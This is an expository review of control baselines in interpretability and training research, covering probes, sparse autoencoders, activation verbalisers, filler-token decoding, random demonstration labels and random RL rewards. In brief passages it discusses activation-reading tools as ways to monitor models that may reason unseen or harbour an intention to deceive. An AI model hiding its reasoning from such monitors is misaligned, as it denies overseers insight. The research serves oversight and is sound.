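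*G* = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

= [*H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)] − [*H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*))]

= *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

The gain is how much uncertainty remains when the probe knows only the word, minus how much remains when it also has the context. To estimate it, a researcher trains the best possible probe on each version and subtracts the losses:

estimated gain = *G* + KL_c − KL_R

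KL_c is the error of the probe on the control vectors, and KL_R is the error of the probe on the full representations. The estimated gain can be negative if KL_R is larger than KL_c, even though the true gain can't be.

Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT, a language model, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. One control used fastText, which gives each word a vector learned from large amounts of text. The other, called one-hot, started with an arbitrary vector for each word and adjusted it while training the probe. The table shows results for four of the languages, in bits.

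| Language | Uncertainty left with BERT | Uncertainty left with fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

On part-of-speech tagging, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages (Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu). The largest gain was 8.8% of the initial uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, which makes tagging a poor test of how a model uses context. Context matters more for dependency labels, such as subject and object, and BERT beat fastText on these in all eleven languages, by 1.2% to 12.2%.

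The count of five out of eleven depends on the choice of control, since BERT beat the one-hot vectors in every language. In theory, fastText and one-hot vectors provide about the same information, because both only identify the word. In English, however, the probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.64 bits with one-hot vectors. FastText tends to give similar words similar vectors, so a probe can handle words missing from its training labels. The comparison with fastText is therefore between two trained representations, and BERT's loss in Finnish doesn't mean that its representations lack information about parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and call for a better definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

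*Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on the baseline alone, with a constant in place of the representation, and another on the baseline and the representation together. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the representation adds. If a baseline provides half a bit about a label and a representation provides a different half bit, subtracting their separate scores gives a gain of zero, while the combined probe can show that the representation adds half a bit. In theory, subtraction and conditional probing agree when the baseline is a control function *c*(*R*), because the representation *R* already contains everything in *c*(*R*). They can differ when the probe is imperfect, because it may not be able to extract all of that information from *R*.

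### How far the two controls agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They rearrange the earlier formulas to give

*H*_q(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL

A probe's loss can be low because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe has learned to use that information well, so a difference in loss between two probes may not reflect a difference in information.

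They also argue that selectivity, if measured with cross-entropy, has nearly the same error as the estimated gain, so the two criteria should favour the same probes. Belinkov's review repeats this conclusion, but the evidence for it is weak. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent of it, because the word determines each label, and their larger probe predicted 92.8% of them correctly.

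Zhu and Rudzicz compared how selectivity and gain rank more than 10,000 probe settings. The rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion had similar correlations with each other, from 0.06 to 0.18. But those correlations are also low, so they show only that all of these measures rank the probes quite differently.

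### Control scores also depend on the representation

Control task scores depend on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe itself can learn, but in their results the same linear probe's control score ranged from 65.2% on ELMo's second layer to 75.7% on the untrained network.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the control task on the language model GPT-2 with trained weights and with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a learned prompt, a set of vectors placed before the input and trained to make GPT-2 itself produce the label.

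| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

All three control scores fell when GPT-2's weights were random, so the scores depended on the model as well as the probe. ELMo's control scores, however, were higher on the untrained network. Training can apparently make arbitrary word labels easier or harder to learn.

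Which probe looks best also depends on the baseline. The learned prompt was the worst by selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the two-layer network and 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet on the random model it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

Li and colleagues favour the second measure. But a learned prompt works by steering the model's own computation, and a random network may have no useful computation to steer. They acknowledge that noise in the untrained model could be preventing the prompt from learning. The prompt's low score on the untrained model may therefore show that prompts don't work on random networks, rather than that the prompt contributed little on the trained model.

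### Choosing what to randomise in recent studies

Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in the training and test sentences, so whatever the probe memorises about them in training still applies at test time. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply the control to whole sentences, which rarely recur. Recent descriptions often leave out the need for repeated inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

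*Cosine Misleads* (2026) applied a version of this to latent visual reasoning by giving each question in the V* benchmark a random answer from A to D and retraining a linear probe to predict it. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the model's computation and below 10 at the position where latent tokens feed back in. The paper attributes any above-chance control score to the probe's capacity. But as with shuffled labels, memorising these answers doesn't help on new questions, so any probe should score about 25%. The selectivity figures are therefore little more than accuracy minus chance, which is still informative about the answers but doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

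*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three controls. The first shuffles the training labels. The second replaces the hidden states with short sequences of characters from the text, to check whether the wording alone predicts the label. The third compresses each representation to 64 numbers with a random matrix. According to the paper, this random projection is not a chance baseline, because much of the original information can survive it.

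In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the control task to positions instead of words. They had a model reason step by step and saved its internal state at each token. They then inserted each state into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. If the answer was correct, they labelled the state "recovering". Linear probes learned to predict this label on 25 tasks.

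States from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by inferring a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this. The first gives all states at the same position one random label. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the share of successes there. They measured how often a probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

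| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The last row shows that, on average, position explains only a small part of the probes' success. But on one task, about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524 with the real labels, slightly worse than with one random label per position.

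Shuffling within positions also breaks the link between the labels and the questions. If some questions are easier to rescue than others, a probe that recognised the easier questions would beat both controls without detecting anything about the particular state. Shuffling the labels among states from the same question would test for this.

### Random features that appear to be encoded

Some studies predict hundreds or thousands of features at once, most of which are absent for any given word. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) examined attempts to use BERT's word vectors to predict how people describe things. One dataset lists 2,526 features, such as "bird" for "raven", across 541 nouns, with about 13 features per noun. The F1 score combines the share of the top ten predictions that are correct with the share of a noun's features that they cover.

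| Features to predict | F1 from BERT | F1 from the features themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Random, with the same number per noun | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Random numbers in every cell | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Random features that keep the original sparsity score 0.10, although BERT can't have learned them, so the real features' lead over the bottom row is weaker evidence of encoding than it looks. The last column shows why all the scores are so low. With the feature lists as both input and target, the same method reaches only 0.27 on the real features, because two-thirds of them apply to just one noun and are almost impossible to learn.

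Sparsity alone doesn't seem to explain the score of 0.10, although Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute it to sparsity. If all 2,526 features were equally likely, ten guesses would include about 0.05 correct ones on average, for an F1 of about 0.005. The higher score suggests that some features were still much more common than others, in which case guessing the common ones for every noun would get some right. A baseline that does this would show how much of the 0.25 depends on BERT.

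A second dataset rates 534 words on 62 scales, such as how bright something is. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with these length differences, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. The names of the scales are the same for every word, so a probe may get much of the ranking right without using the word.

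### Information that a model may not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is available in a model's representations, not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment that trained models on data where a property never varied, so the property could not have helped with their task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

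To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers often delete the direction in the representation that the probe relied on and check whether the model's performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this doesn't remove the information. In small networks that tracked things like the depth of nested brackets, a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the first in nearly every case. In one case, the probe's score went from 0.987 to 0.988. This can happen if a representation stores the same value in two places, because deleting one copy leaves the other readable.

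Jiang therefore kept training probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe could beat chance, or until a fixed limit. Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain, so as a control Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting the probes' directions reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the models depended on something in those directions, although it could include other information stored alongside the property the probes predicted.

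## Interpretability scores on untrained networks and without activations

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, such as part of speech. Other interpretability tools describe a network's internal activity without starting from a chosen property. Sparse autoencoders split the activity into many separate parts, and verbalisers translate it into sentences. Researchers have tested the scores for these tools by randomising the network, randomising part of the tool, or withholding the network's activity.

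### How sparse autoencoders work

A language model's representation of a token at a given layer is also called an activation. Each of its numbers tends to respond to many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret by itself. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, and only a few features are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. It learns to rewrite each activation *x* as

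*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *z* is the strength of that direction in *x*. A direction and its strength together make up a unit. The encoder computes the strengths from *x*, and the decoder stores the directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, an autoencoder might have 73,728 units, with 80 to 320 active at once.

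Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Another is an automatic interpretability score, which typically works like this:

1. Collect the passages of text that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Have a language model write a short description of what they have in common.
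3. Give a language model this description and a mix of passages that do and don't activate the unit.
4. Score how well it tells them apart.

A high score shows that the description predicts when the unit is active. A unit that responds only to the word "Tuesday" would get an extremely high score, although recognising one word takes little computation.

### Randomising the network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three random versions and a noise control. Researchers had earlier run similar checks on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a prediction.

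| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

The re-randomised weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones they replaced. In every version, the autoencoder itself was trained normally.

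For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks. The two differed more clearly in small models, where random networks had relatively low interpretability scores, so the paper's title is too general.

A random network can produce interpretable units because it still processes each word consistently. Suppose its input is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and *z* holds their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *WDz*, which has the same strengths in new directions, so an autoencoder can still find units for individual words. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks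 seemed to preserve this sparse structure or even strengthen it. They leave open how much this explains the language-model results.

The noise control removes the consistency of the embeddings, because the same word gets a different one each time. Its low score shows that the scoring procedure doesn't rate everything highly, so a lenient judge alone doesn't explain the high scores on random networks. But the control doesn't measure the effect of training, because its other weights are trained.

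Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differ in how many tokens activate a unit. They measured this with entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each token's share of the unit's total activation in its strongest examples. A unit that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the units became more abstract. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in later layers. However, the noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction.

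### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They studied trained language models and randomised part of the autoencoder, using three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and training adjusts only the rest of the autoencoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
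- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which activations each unit responds to, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The two studies test different claims. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high score need not reflect anything the network learned. If Korznikov and colleagues' baselines score high, an autoencoder can score high without finding the network's own directions. Neither result implies the other, because an autoencoder could correctly recover the simple word features of a random network or miss the learned features of a trained one.

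Korznikov and colleagues added two scores. Sparse probing trains a probe to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant unit. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the unit strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. The table shows results for one autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

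| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each baseline figure is from the best baseline for that score. The sparse-probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the causal-editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline does this well on all three scores. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of units had an interpretability score above 0.7.

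The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered two designs at three places in two language models. On each of the other two scores in the table, they were significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons. Each condition had only three seeds, so the comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the autoencoders performed equally well.

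Correcting for chance also widens the gaps. On sparse probing, the corrected score is 0.44 for the fully trained autoencoder, 0.38 for the frozen decoder and 0.32 for the soft-frozen one. On causal editing, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. At the other two places Korznikov and colleagues tested, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there are uninformative.

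The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline but also the least random. Its directions can take the form 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can still bring a direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, which is a substantial learned component. A stricter version, which requires a similarity of at least 0.95 to the random start, limits this to about 0.3. It still scored 0.681 on causal editing and 0.637 on sparse probing, which is better evidence for the paper's argument.

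Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the features could be recovered and the test could detect it. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

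No independent reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Korznikov and colleagues respond to one likely objection, that units may be meaningful in groups rather than individually. When the probe could use five units, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.849 and the best baseline 0.797. They count this small gap against the objection, but it is larger than the 0.03 gap with one unit. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

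### Translating activations into text

A verbaliser is a language model that receives the activations of another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verbaliser's answers contain "privileged" information, which is available from the target's activations but not from the text it was reading.

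Li and colleagues studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into a verbaliser without special training. LIT inserts the activations of all the tokens and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The test questions came from earlier work and were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As a control, the researchers gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, without any activations.

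| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

A verbaliser could answer these questions by recovering the words "United States" from the activations and then using its own knowledge that the currency is the dollar. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary language model given only the reconstructed text averaged 64% on the same questions, the same as LIT. The verbaliser may well be reading the activations, but these tasks can't show that it reports anything beyond the input text.

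They then trained target models on facts about fictional people, which the verbaliser had not seen. In the first version, a person's name hinted at the other facts. The second version shuffled the facts among the people to remove these hints, and the third used invented names and answers. The table shows accuracy on country of origin with Llama.

| Facts the target model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
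| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related to the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Entirely invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, LIT beats the text-only control by 36 points. Its answers were probably guesses based on the names rather than on privileged information, because its accuracy falls to 3% when the names no longer help. LIT may have beaten the control because it was trained to give short answers, and only the first 20 or so tokens counted.

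In a further test, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts and the target model had not. A faithful verbaliser should have failed, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50% across the two methods and six kinds of question. Guessing accounts for some of this accuracy, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

The zeros for invented facts are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, but they did not confirm that the activations they used contained the facts in a readable form. A linear probe they trained on a larger set of invented facts got only 18–38% right. A stronger positive control would use facts that a probe can read easily from the same activations.

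A fair test needs questions whose answers depend on the target model. Li and colleagues suggest using facts that only the target has learned, or inputs to which the target and the verbaliser would give different answers. The experimenter can then check whether the verbaliser's answer depends on the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test, using three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The same verbaliser gave three different answers for the same text, so it can't have been relying on the text alone.

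That verbaliser belongs to a newer family of tools, introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

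These tools have also outperformed the text alone in one test. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B had to identify attributes such as an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 prompt wordings, it was more accurate reading descriptions of a few activations than reading the essay. The descriptions were therefore useful, but the clues were already in the essay, and the verbaliser may only have made them easier to notice.

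Such tools could help with monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that techniques for inspecting a model's activations directly are becoming more urgent, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

### Decoding what a model computes over filler tokens

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested a simpler way of reading internal states, and it passed a mismatched-input control. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and made it answer immediately. It was right 54% of the time, rising to about 72% when they put at least 100 meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, before the answer. They then tried to recover the intermediate number, here Mozart's age of 35, from the model's internal states at the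 dots:

1. Convert the state at each dot, in each layer of the second half of the model, into word probabilities, as if it were the final layer. This technique is called the logit lens.
2. Subtract the average probabilities across all the questions, to remove tokens that are always likely.
3. Add up the results across layers and dots, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Show this list, without the question, to a judge model and ask which number it points to.

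With ten dots, the first guess of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right for 74.6% of the 350 questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list of decoded tokens from a different question, this fell to 0.6% (2 questions). The judge still received a normal list and the same instructions, so unfamiliar input can't explain the drop. Guessing typical ages or atomic numbers can't explain the 74.6% either, since the judge could have done that equally well with the wrong list. The decoded tokens must therefore contain information specific to each question.

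The control doesn't show where the judge got the number. If the list included "Mozart", the judge could supply 35 from its own knowledge, just as a verbaliser can. But for these 350 questions, the highest-ranked number in the list was correct 66.0% of the time without any judge.

The judge mattered more when the question asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers. The two atomic numbers ranked first and second in the list for only 35.2% of questions, but a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified both for 82.3%. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still identified both for 39.2%. This suggests that Sonnet often worked out the numbers from element names, although Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects numbers from the list rather than generating them.

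Small systems of equations give better evidence that the states contain more than the question's wording. The questions did not state the intermediate value, and the judge could not know it. That value was among the top two numbers for 82.1% of questions, and adding a judge made almost no difference.

Swapping the decoded lists also can't show whether DeepSeek V3 uses the information, because the swap happens after the model has finished. Brauer and colleagues therefore swapped the stored internal states at the dots between paired questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The states at the dots therefore influence the answer, though usually not enough to replace it.

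All of these tasks have an intermediate step that is a single number or name. The logit lens can only show information that maps onto the model's vocabulary, so these results don't establish that it could reveal a plan or an intention to deceive.

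## Random text, labels and rewards in prompting and training

A model often scores higher on a benchmark after it has seen a few solved examples or had further training. To test whether it learned from the content of the examples or training, experimenters make the labels, text or rewards random and check how much of the gain remains.

### Random labels in few-shot prompts

In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. For example, a prompt might show several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review for the model to label. The model's weights don't change, so anything new it learns comes from the prompt.

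*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared prompts with no demonstrations, with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and with 16 demonstrations whose labels were drawn at random from the possible labels. It used 26 datasets where the model chooses among given options. Its "12 models" were six language models, each used with two scoring methods. The direct method compares how probable each label is given the text, and the channel method compares how probable the text is given each label.

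Demonstrations with correct labels usually beat no demonstrations, and randomizing the labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. With two options, a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried using only wrong labels. In three of four combinations of model and task type, at least 92% of the gain from demonstrations remained. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10 points.

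Other changes to the demonstrations often affected scores more. Replacing their texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method. Removing either the texts or the labels, so that the prompt no longer showed pairs, left scores close to or below those with no demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers.

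This result leaves open whether models can learn a new rule from correct labels. A model that can already recognise a positive review has little to learn from them, and Min and colleagues note that artificial tasks may depend more on the labels.

Effects on individual datasets can also be larger than the averages. On one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's performance by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite two later studies that qualify their result. Junyeob Kim and colleagues (2022) found that reversed labels substantially lowered classification performance. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found that, in demonstrations that include written reasoning, using reasoning from a different example hurt performance significantly, while errors such as wrong equations mattered less than expected.

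### Random text as a control for prompt length

Demonstrations sometimes lower a model's accuracy. One possible reason is that they distort its internal representation of the question, in which case larger changes to the representation should go with worse results. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this "distortion hypothesis" on 12 models. The prompts with demonstrations were five to eight times as long as those without, and a longer prompt can change the representation whatever it contains. The control separates the two effects as follows:

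1. Record the model's representation at the point where it answers, without demonstrations.
2. Add demonstrations and measure the shift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new representations.
3. Replace the demonstrations with random text of the same length and measure the shift again.
4. Subtract the second shift from the first. Ovcharov calls the remainder the content delta.

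For Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with demonstrations and 0.252 with random text, so 79% of it appeared without meaningful content. For Granite 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.610 and 0.087, or 14%. The abstract attributes 40–79% of the shift to length, but the results table gives a range of 11–79%, with only three models above 40%.

The distortion hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between the content delta and the benefit from demonstrations, but the correlation was positive on both a news-classification task (Spearman's ρ = 0.648, *p* = 0.043) and a legal task (ρ = 0.588, *p* = 0.074).

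This is weak evidence of a positive relationship. Two of the 12 models gave invalid outputs, so the correlation is based on only ten. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.91, and even that assumes the models are independent, although three are different sizes of Qwen3. The published figures imply that leaving out Llama lowers the correlation to about 0.52 and leaving out Granite raises it to about 0.87, although the paper says that leaving out Granite lowers it to 0.50.

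The control also changed the result less than the paper suggests. Ovcharov contrasts the 0.648 with a correlation of 0.20 for the uncorrected shift, but Spearman's ρ for that shift, calculated from the same table, is about 0.42. The correlation was thus already positive before the correction for length, and the control strengthened it.

Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from demonstrations in its unusual words and structure as well as its meaning. The control also measures representations rather than accuracy. Measuring accuracy with random text in place of the demonstrations would show more directly whether a longer prompt hurts performance.

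Ovcharov measured accuracy in a separate test on Llama. The model scored 58.3% without demonstrations, 55.9% with them, and 59.3% when Ovcharov blocked the final token from drawing on them. Ovcharov concludes that the demonstrations harm this model. But the test had 204 questions, so these scores correspond to 119, 114 and 121 correct answers, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

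### Training with random rewards

Developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model practises on questions with known answers, and a program rewards it for getting them right. One widely used method, GRPO, works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
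3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

A random-reward control replaces the answer checker with a coin flip. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 still give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, but right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

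In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

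For Qwen, random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, so only 7.7 points clearly depended on rewarding the right answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a contest newer than the models, correct rewards clearly outperformed random ones for Qwen too.

### Why random rewards might raise a score

One explanation is that training reinforced a useful tendency to write code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training.

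Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so only the lower limit can affect it. Clipping therefore restrains decreases for very likely words but not increases, which can favour what the model already tends to write. The main runs without clipping did not reproduce the gain, but other runs without it improved or worsened by chance.

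Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark's problems in its original training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

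This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused the whole gain. Unlike the MATH-500 problems, the arithmetic problems are long calculations with awkward decimals, and the habits that help on MATH-500 may be less useful for them.

A third possibility is that the starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a question. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, which needs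 no training, before researchers claim that its reasoning improved.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises the model's existing accuracy. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce them less often. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. These explanations are also compatible, since a model could have memorised some problems and done worse on others because of its prompt.

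### Random rewards with five kinds of training text

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, made the training questions random as well. They took a checkpoint, or saved copy, from late in the training of the language model OLMo-2 and updated it 500 times with coin-flip rewards. They then tested it on 200 new arithmetic word problems, on which it had scored 20.5% before the updates.

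In four conditions, the training text appeared inside a template with instructions to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give a final answer. The fifth used random tokens without the template. Each run used a different training seed.

| Training text | Runs | Mean final score | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original word problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
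| The same problems with words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens in the template | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Training with random rewards lowered the mean score in four of the five conditions. The exception was the condition with unrelated questions, because of two of its 16 runs; the other 14 averaged 16.8%. Four runs with correct rewards on the original problems ended between 99% and 100%, so the procedure can teach this model the task when the rewards are correct.

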